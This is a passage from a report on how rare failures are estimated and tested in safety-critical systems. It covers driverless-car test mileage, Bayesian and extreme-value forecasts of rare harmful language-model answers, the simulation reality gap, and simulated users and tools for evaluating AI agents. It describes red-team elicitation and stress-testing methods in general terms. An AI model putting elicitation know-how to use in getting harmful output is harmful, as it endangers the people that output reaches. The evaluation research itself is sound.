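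Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Their main argument concerns what a tester can learn from a perfect record. If the tester starts with no information about the failure rate, and the system runs for t0 hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

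t0 / (t0 + t).

If a tester starts with no strong belief about a system's reliability, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running as long again without a failure. By the same calculation, an AI system that gets through a million test conversations without a failure has a one in eleven chance of getting through the next 10 million without one. The tester can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief that the system is reliable. A tester who claims, after a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed it before the test started.

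Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because flight controls read their inputs ten or more times a second. A chatbot is closer to the exception, since a developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They expected the doubt to shift to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an answer is correct. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect, and they rejected the common reading that their original paper had set a fixed one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

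### Where 275 million miles comes from

The best-known application of these ideas is to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, take human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The number of miles without a death that would show a lower rate is

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million.

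A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just bound it, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. The requirement also depends on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death are enough.

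Less severe events are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim that self-driving cars have a lower rate. But Google's test cars had already been in two crashes with injuries in about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries. Their calculation also requires the software to stay the same for 12.5 years, which no developer would want.

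### Adding evidence from before the test

If testing cannot provide enough evidence, some of it has to come from elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can combine that other evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car or program, so the answer may depend on details the assessor made up.

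Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies the prior only partially, with a statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below this value". The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable answer, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

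Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most b, which is larger. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, where a good system is most likely to fail the test, and the rest just above b, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is therefore at least

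θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For b, take the human death rate, and for ε, a tenth of it:

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 524 million |
| 50 per cent | 300 million |
| 90 per cent | 76 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

An assessor who is 50 per cent confident before testing that the vehicle meets the safety target needs more test miles than Kalra and Paddock's formula requires, although Bayesian and classical confidence are not strictly comparable. Only a strong prior greatly reduces the miles needed, so the debate is then about what could justify one.

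The evidence must not come from the test miles, because that would count them twice. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work that uses experience with similar earlier systems, reasons to think the software has no faults, and safe operation before an update. Proofs and careful engineering are reasons to think the software has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini think these support the claim that a program is free of faults, not that it fails at some particular low rate.

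Experience with earlier systems is weaker support than it looks. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if all n earlier products of a development method met their target, and the assessor knew nothing else, the expected probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give a probability of 90 per cent. But someone would first have to show that each of the eight met its target, which would take hundreds of millions of miles per product. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and in 1993 there was no accepted measure of similarity for software. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

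If a failure occurs during the test, the least favourable prior can put θ at a failure rate of exactly zero, where any failure is impossible, and confidence in the system collapses. To avoid this, the assessor must also name a failure rate that the system cannot realistically beat. The type of failure also matters. A monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log records failures without their type, even an attempt to use it cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

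Developers can also release a system in stages. In a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping", a small fleet drives first, and its safe operation justifies a larger one. This limits the harm while confidence is low, but collecting the evidence still exposes people to the risk.

### Extrapolating from near failures

Some passes in a run without failures are much closer to failure than others, but a count of passes doesn't show the difference. For a language model, this closeness can be measured as the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, since the same query can produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest among far more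 queries.

Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of every query in the test, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies.
2. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
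4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one at which S equals 1/n.

If the line is right, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log q by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then that one query in 10,000 has a probability above 10^−4.5, or about 0.00003, and one in 10 million has a probability above about 0.013. Over 10 million queries, a model that never misbehaved in the test would therefore be expected to receive one that elicits the misbehavior more than once in a hundred tries.

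To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets, and compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The figures below are the average logarithmic errors of the forecasts, converted into factors.

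| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |

A factor of 50 is a large error, though forecasts from 1,000 queries were more accurate than those from 100. For the highest elicitation probability, 72 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low, which is the dangerous direction. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete replies and looked for a key term, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 from using the highest value in the test as the forecast. Sampling takes a lot of compute, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that importance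 sampling, which draws likely failures more often and corrects for it afterwards, can reduce the amount needed.

The forecast depends on the tail of the scores continuing in a straight line. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this, because the highest values from many distributions follow the same pattern, the Gumbel distribution. But the theory also allows two other patterns. Jones and colleagues justify their choice by an analogy with how language models improve during training, and because it often works. They tested it on at most a thousand times as many queries as the forecast used, all from the same source. They did not compare any forecast with the behavior of a released product, which OpenAI later did with its own forecasts.

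A later test was less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated to only eight times as many prompts.

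Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the tail follows a straight line. The forecast is too low if the true tail bends upwards and too high if it bends downwards. The second is that the test contains every kind of query that produces the highest scores. A kind of prompt that appears once in a hundred million will almost certainly be missing from a million test prompts but will turn up about a hundred times in ten billion real ones. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on that kind, no forecasting method based only on common prompts can help.

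They therefore propose changing the model instead, by training it until the forecast from a small sample matches the model's worst behaviour on a large one. In a game in which the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the error for one small model typically fell by a factor of 3.3.

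## Simulation of vehicles, and how it compares with real tests

A car maker that cannot drive 275 million test miles can simulate them, and can include situations too dangerous to stage on a road. But every simulated mile depends on models of streets, sensors, vehicles and people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways in which errors in these models mislead testers. If the simulation is easier than reality, the car passes tests it would fail on the road, and its developers gain false confidence. If the simulation produces failures that would not happen in reality, engineers waste time on faults in the simulator.

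### The parts of a simulated drive

A driving test has six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the scenario (the road and the weather), the actors (other road users), perception (the sensors and their data), localisation (the estimate of the car's position), actuation (steering, braking and the car's motion), and the computer that runs the driving software. In a software-in-the-loop test, only the driving software is real. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the real control computer. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives simulated surroundings. People use these labels loosely, and Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell from a label alone which parts were real.

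Recorded drives are the cheapest source of scenarios. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data to new software and compare its decisions with what the car did. This is an open-loop check, because the recording stays the same whatever the software decides. If the original car passed a parked van at 30 miles per hour and the new software brakes for it, the next image still shows the view from a car moving at that speed.

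Engineers can close part of the loop by extracting the other road users' paths from the recording and letting the new software drive a simulated car among them. But those road users still follow their recorded paths and don't react to the simulated car. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit the simulated car, causing a false alarm.

To test how driving software interacts with traffic, a simulator needs other road users who react to what the car does. The tester can control them with simple rules, such as keeping a two-second gap, or with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Either way, the test relies on an assumption about how people behave. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, software that pulls out recklessly will look safe.

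The simulator may also supply what the car's sensors would detect. Some tests instead give the planning software an exact list of nearby objects, so the car cannot overlook a pedestrian. Others compute camera images and lidar measurements (distances found with laser pulses) from a three-dimensional model of the street. Newer methods learn from recordings. Neural rendering reconstructs a recorded street and draws it from new viewpoints, and generative models produce entirely new images.

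How realistic a simulator needs to be depends on the purpose of the test. A simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce.

### From a cut-in to a set of parameters

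Testers need a way to turn a traffic situation into something a simulator can run. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) credits the PEGASUS project, a German research programme, with describing scenarios at several levels of abstraction. For a car that cuts in, they look like this:

- Functional: a sentence, such as "on a motorway, a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the automated car".
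- Abstract: formal conditions, for instance that the other car starts in the adjacent lane and ends up ahead in the same lane.
- Logical: a list of parameters with their ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 15 metres per second.
- Concrete: one value for each parameter, which the simulator can run.

A simplified calculation shows how the parameters decide the outcome. Suppose the other car moves in at a constant speed and the automated car is faster by Δv. If the automated car takes t seconds to react and then brakes at b metres per second squared, it needs a gap of at least

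Δv · t + Δv² / (2b).

With t = 0.5 and b = 5, a speed difference of 5 metres per second requires a gap of 5 metres, and a difference of 10 metres per second requires 15 metres. A concrete scenario with a difference of 10 metres per second and a gap of 12 metres therefore ends in a collision.

No such formula exists for real driving software, which may detect the other car late or wrongly predict what it will do, so testers have to run the simulation. If they describe the cut-in with five parameters and try every combination of 20 values for each, they need 3.2 million runs. With ten parameters, they would need about ten trillion.

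### Searching for failures

A search algorithm can find failures with far fewer runs if each run produces a score instead of just a pass or fail. One common score is the smallest distance between the car and any other road user, minus the distance that counts as unsafe. A positive score is a pass, but a score just above zero is a near miss, and the algorithm tries more scenarios like it. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps the scenarios with the lowest scores, changes or recombines their parameters, and repeats. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) cites several studies that use evolutionary search or fuzzing, in which a program makes many small changes to a test.

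Such a search can get stuck around one kind of near miss and overlook other failures. It can also converge on errors in the simulator, since a bug that makes cars collide produces the same low score as a fault in the driving software. And it may find failures that are possible but irrelevant, such as a collision with a driver who swerves across three lanes for no reason.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find near collisions in the ACAS X aircraft system, and researchers later applied it to cars. A second program controls the car's surroundings. At each moment it chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's pace or a sensor error, and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a collision, the program receives a large penalty, though a smaller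 one if the car came close to colliding. It learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, net of penalties.

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward reflects how likely the whole sequence is. Suppose a collision can result from one extreme sensor error with probability 1 in 10,000, or from three independent moderate errors with probability 1 in 10 each. The three errors together have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the program gets a higher reward for choosing them. An engineer who looked only at extreme single errors would miss the more likely cause of a collision. But the probability of the most likely sequence is not the failure rate, because many other sequences may also end in a collision.

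### Recovering a failure rate

Importance sampling turns a deliberately biased selection of scenarios into an estimate of how often failures happen in ordinary traffic. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the number of runs.

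Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in happens once in a million encounters, and the car always fails when it does. The tester makes this cut-in happen once in a hundred simulated encounters, so its weight is 10^−6 / 10^−2 = 10^−4. About 100 of 10,000 runs will then fail, and the estimate is

100 × 10^−4 / 10,000 = 10^−6.

Random sampling from ordinary traffic would need 10^8 runs to produce 100 failures, which gives an estimate with a random error of about 10 per cent. Importance sampling gives the same precision with a ten-thousandth of the runs.

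In practice, weights differ from run to run. If one of the 100 failures had a weight of 10^−2 instead of 10^−4, it alone would double the estimate. A large weight means that the tester sampled a scenario rarely relative to its share of traffic. If the tester's selection never includes some kind of failure, the estimate excludes it, and nothing in the result shows the omission.

A more basic problem is that p(x) comes from a model of traffic, which may be wrong. Suppose the car fails whenever the driver who cuts in brakes harder than a certain limit, and the model assumes that braking strength follows a normal distribution. If the limit is 4.75 standard deviations above the average, the model gives a failure rate of one in a million. If the real standard deviation is 10 per cent larger, the true rate is about eight in a million. The simulated runs would look the same, because the error affects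 only their weights. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Braking this hard is so rare that recorded drives contain few examples to correct the model with.

The best-known application is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Feng, Sun and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time but occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving data, so they removed the uneventful moments and trained the network only on situations in which a manoeuvre could matter. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks among these simulated vehicles. They reported that their method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less testing than ordinary sampling. The failure rates they estimated still depended on a model of traffic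 based on recorded human driving.

### Generated driving worlds

Neural networks can now generate much of the simulated world. In March 2025, the British self-driving company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates video for several cameras at once and lets users specify the car's movements, other road users and the weather. Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer, from the same year, turns the plain output of a conventional simulator into realistic video.

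In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive environments. Waymo's model produces both camera and lidar data. In one demonstration, Waymo's software evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. The simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated sensor data. This addresses the main weakness of replay, since the generated part can show what the sensors would detect after the software departs from the recorded path.

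A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that ordinary simulators are limited by the data companies collect on the road, and that the new model can produce situations the company's fleet has never encountered. This makes the model useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how often they would occur. A generated video of a wrong-way driver doesn't show how common wrong-way drivers are, so the tester has to get that probability from another source.

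A generated scene can also look right but behave wrongly. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that a learned simulator may match its recordings and still go wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. They recommend checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. If a pedestrian appeared in the camera image but not in the lidar data, for example, the driving software would be responding to a conflict that the simulator created. They also recommend evaluating a simulator on data used to train neither the simulator nor the driving software.

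### The same pedestrian in simulation and on a track

Checking whether a simulated result is right requires repeating the test physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, using a Lincoln MKZ that ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They built a detailed digital copy of the site from laser scans and photographs, then tested the same scenario both in simulation and at the real site.

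In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three parameters describe the pedestrian's movement: the delay before starting (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The researchers ran 1,294 simulations with random parameter values, and about 2 per cent were unsafe.

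They chose seven of these simulations for the track: two failures, three passes with parameters close to those of failures, and two passes with parameters close only to those of other passes. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up the equipment took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

| Simulated result | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
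|---|---|---|---|
| Failure F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 |
| Failure F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 |
| Marginal pass M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal pass M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 |
| Marginal pass M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 |
| Clear pass S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 |
| Clear pass S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 |

Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on simulated passes, 14 were safe. The exception was a run of M3, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. M3 had the second-largest distance of all seven simulations, so the simulated distance did not predict the near miss. A better warning was that M3's parameters were close to those of simulated failures.

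If the eight runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of simulated failures that also occur on the track would be about 25 to 92 per cent. But the runs came from only two scenarios, so they were not fully independent. The researchers also did not track-test another group of simulated failures, those with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

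The track was not a perfect reference either. The dummy's platform could not start automatically at the right time, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. In M2, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs that were meant to be identical. To separate such differences from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timing from the track. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths still differed by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that combines errors in place and time. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. The researchers concluded that they could use the simulator to identify useful tests, but that it was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

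The recordings showed why the car failed. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs, it alternated between yielding and driving on, and in the remaining run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A developer can work on faults like these even if the simulated failure rate is wrong.

### Small cars with digital twins

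Full-size tests are too expensive for hundreds of comparisons, so other researchers use small cars. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale car and a digital twin that simulates the car, its camera and its 11-metre track. They tested three neural networks that steer by camera, all of which could drive 50 laps under normal conditions without leaving the track.

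The researchers then altered the camera images while the car was driving. Some alterations imitated noise, blur, bad weather or poor lighting. Others were adversarial, meaning an algorithm designed them to make the car veer to one side. The researchers ran 321 pairs of tests, each with one simulated and one physical lap.

The physical car did worse than the simulated car under noise, blur and similar corruptions. Of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the physical car passed 61, or 71 per cent. In 21 of the other 25, it left the track and could not recover. Simulated failures predicted the physical result more reliably than simulated passes did. About nine in ten also occurred physically, although this is an estimate because the published totals do not match exactly. With adversarial images, the simulated car failed more often than the physical one. It failed 32 of 36 tests, and the physical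 car failed 22 of those 32. Stocco and colleagues suggest that attacks work better on clean, predictable simulated images than on noisy real ones.

The researchers conclude that developers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. The evidence for this is thin, with only 36 pairs on one track and one kind of attack. They trained each network design twice, once on simulated laps and once on physical laps, so every pair compares two different networks as well as two environments. They also drove each lap only once, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance.

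In normal driving, the distributions of the networks' steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths differed. Someone who compared only the steering commands would have wrongly concluded that the simulator was accurate.

The simulations could help researchers decide what to test physically. The researchers measured how much each network's output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, a common way to estimate uncertainty. If they had skipped the physical test whenever a network passed in simulation with below-median uncertainty, they would have avoided 44 of 86 physical tests and missed 4 of 25 failures.

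### Finding which part of the simulation is wrong

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, improved on this design by running the same driving software in every environment. They also added two intermediate kinds of test. In one, the real car moved around a room while its software received fully simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted.

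They tested two systems, one that steers directly from camera images and one that uses lidar to locate obstacles and then plans a path. Both completed an easy course in every environment. The table shows how many runs failed on a harder course, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in a second room with an unfamiliar background.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Reality |
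|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation was wrong in both directions. On the harder course, it also ranked the lidar system above the camera system, which did better in reality. Developers often use simulators to compare two versions of their software, assuming that errors will affect both equally, but the errors here did not affect the two systems equally.

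To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded, which shows that the system had failed because it did not perceive the obstacles correctly. The simulated car also moved inaccurately, travelling 30 per cent too far for the same throttle commands and turning left much too tightly. Using a real car with simulated sensor data removed most of these movement errors, but the verdicts became reliable only with real sensor data.

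Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test, although each comparison involved only three to eight runs. It needs a physical car and a room, so a developer cannot run thousands of copies overnight. All of these tests took place indoors at low speed with stationary obstacles, so they provide little evidence about how well simulators reproduce traffic.

### When simulators disagree

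Testers without a physical car can check whether two simulators agree, but often the results differ. Stocco and colleagues cite work by Borg and colleagues that found low agreement between two simulation platforms, and Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues report similar findings for driver-assistance systems. If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong for that test, but agreement is weaker evidence because they may share an error. For example, if neither models the glare of a low sun, a car that cannot drive in it will pass in both. Some methods combine several simulators' predictions or search for failures across them, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that the benefits of these methods do not show that simulators that agree with each other also agree with reality.

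A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. When Fremont and colleagues repeated simulations with identical settings, the largest difference between the paths was 1 to 4 metres or seconds. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, where small differences in timing can change a decision.

A single pass therefore proves little about such a system. If the system fails a scenario in 20 per cent of identical runs, five runs will all pass about a third of the time. Repeating the runs shows how much the results vary, but it cannot correct an error that all the runs share.

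### How often simulated verdicts hold up

The paired experiments give these rates:

| Experiment | Simulated failures confirmed | Simulated passes confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size car and pedestrian | 5 of 8 | 14 of 15 |
| Small car, corrupted images | About 9 in 10 | 61 of 86 |
| Small car, adversarial images | 22 of 32 | 4 of 4 |
| Small car, obstacles and unfamiliar room | 0 of 5 | 17 of 24 |

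The first and last rows count physical runs of tests that had failed or passed in simulation, and the other two count pairs of single runs. Averaging the rows would be misleading because the researchers chose the scenarios for different reasons. The rates also depend on how common failures are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 scenarios would cause a real failure. A simulator that catches all 10, but wrongly reports failures in one in a thousand safe scenarios, produces about 10 false alarms, so only half of its reported failures are real. If a simulator misses 5 of the 10, real tests would still confirm more than 99.9 per cent of its passes, because almost every scenario is safe. A high share of confirmed passes is therefore not evidence that a simulator catches rare failures.

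Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues want researchers to report all four combinations of simulated and physical verdicts, and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit. Their review of 235 studies shows that the field is far from doing this. Three-quarters of the studies propose ways to make simulation more realistic, but only 61 measure more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes, and only three measure all four. More realistic images may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error may turn a pass into a failure if the car brakes at the last moment.

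An imperfect simulator can still make physical tests more informative. Sim2Val, one of the methods in the review, uses a statistical technique called control variates. The tester runs some scenarios both physically and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. The estimate of a quantity such as the average smallest distance is then

R + β(S_all − S_pairs),

where R is the average of the physical results, S_pairs the average of the simulated results for the same scenarios, S_all the average of all simulated results, and β a number chosen to fit the data. If the paired scenarios happened to be easier than most, the simulations reveal this and the formula corrects for it. A simulator that always overestimates distances by a metre does no harm, because the error cancels in the brackets.

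The gain from combining simulated runs with physical tests depends on the correlation ρ between their results. With enough simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ². For the same precision, the tester then needs only about a fifth as many physical tests if ρ = 0.9, but three quarters as many if ρ = 0.5. The technique is of little use for rare crashes, because the tester cannot tell from a hundred physical runs without a crash whether simulated crashes correspond to real ones.

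Simulation can also be useful without predicting how vehicles will perform on real roads. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the open-source simulator CARLA, pairs each route that contains something unfamiliar with a familiar route in the same place and with the same traffic. The difference in performance between the two routes shows how much the unfamiliar element affects driving in that simulator. The benchmark's developers do not argue that the results transfer directly to real driving.

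### Rules on simulator credibility

Regulators accept simulated tests as evidence if the manufacturer can show that its simulator is credible. The European Union set out requirements in August 2022 in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles. They closely follow guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes technical rules for much of the world. The guidelines ask about five properties:

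- Capability: what can the simulation do, and what are the risks of using it?
- Accuracy: how well does it reproduce physical measurements?
- Correctness: are its data and algorithms sound?
- Usability: do the people who run it have the necessary training?
- Fitness for purpose: does it suit the vehicle and the operating conditions?

The manufacturer has to document where its data came from, check the simulation software for errors and compare simulated with physical tests. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, the guidelines also call for the manufacturer to justify any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios in which it made these comparisons. For example, a manufacturer whose simulator matches track tests of cut-ins at 80 kilometres per hour would need to justify relying on it at 130. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, also combines simulated tests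 with physical checks. Its procedure allows the simulation to assume perfect perception, so a good result does not show whether the car would have noticed the obstacle.

The UNECE forum adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and that their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release and have their safety management audited.

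The forum adopted two sets of rules, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan together developed the first, a global technical regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Countries have to turn a regulation of this type into national law, and China is already preparing mandatory standards based on this one. The second belongs to an older UN agreement under which participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

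Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while an automatically generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure under the older agreement, which gives countries six months to object. If January 2027 is correct, then as of October 2026 the forum had adopted the rules but manufacturers could not yet obtain approvals under that agreement.

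Neither the EU rules nor the UN guidelines set a single figure for how closely a simulator must match reality. The manufacturer proposes the measures and thresholds, and the authority judges whether they are adequate. The manufacturer also has to estimate the simulator's uncertainty so it can add a safety margin to the results. In test M3 of the pedestrian experiment, for example, the smallest distance in simulation was 3.9 metres larger than in the worst track run. If the researchers had required a margin of that size on top of the 2.5-metre limit, none of the five simulated passes they repeated on the track would have counted as a pass.

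## Simulated users, tools and tasks for language models

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Just as a driving simulator has to supply streets and other road users, a simulation for testing an agent has to supply the people it talks to, the tools it uses and a way to judge the result.

The simplest simulated user is a script, a fixed list of messages. Like a recorded drive, a script can't react to what the agent does, so if the agent asks an unexpected question, the next message won't answer it. Testers therefore often let a second language model play the user. The tools can be real programs in a sandbox (an isolated computer where deleting a file does no harm), or another model can write the tools' replies. The grader can be a program that inspects the final state of the computer, a language model that reads the transcript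 (a judge), or a person.

### Early tests with simulated users and tools

τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, is a widely used test with a simulated user. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, with written instructions such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent being tested gets the company's rules and tools for reading and changing its database, but it has to find out from the customer what they want. The agent passes if the database ends up exactly as expected and the agent's messages contain all the required information, which a program checks by searching for set strings of text (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

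The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so τ-bench also measures how consistently an agent solves the same task. In 2024, agents based on GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and had less than a 25 per cent chance of solving the same shop task eight times in a row.

The tools in τ-bench are simple database functions. Making a working copy of a bank's payment system or a building's door locks takes much longer. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) avoided that work by having GPT-4 imitate the tools, writing what each would return based on its description. This let the researchers test agents on 144 cases with 36 sets of tools, many of which would have been dangerous to use for real. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen; the rest were false alarms. Imitated tools can also hide failures, for example if the model returns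 a file that the agent deleted twenty steps earlier. OpenAI later used its own tool simulator to replay real agent sessions.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri in October 2025 because researchers could not test enough behaviours by hand. Petri uses three language models: the target (the model under test), an auditor that simulates everything around it, and a judge. According to Anthropic, a test starts from a short text and runs without further human input until the scores are ready:

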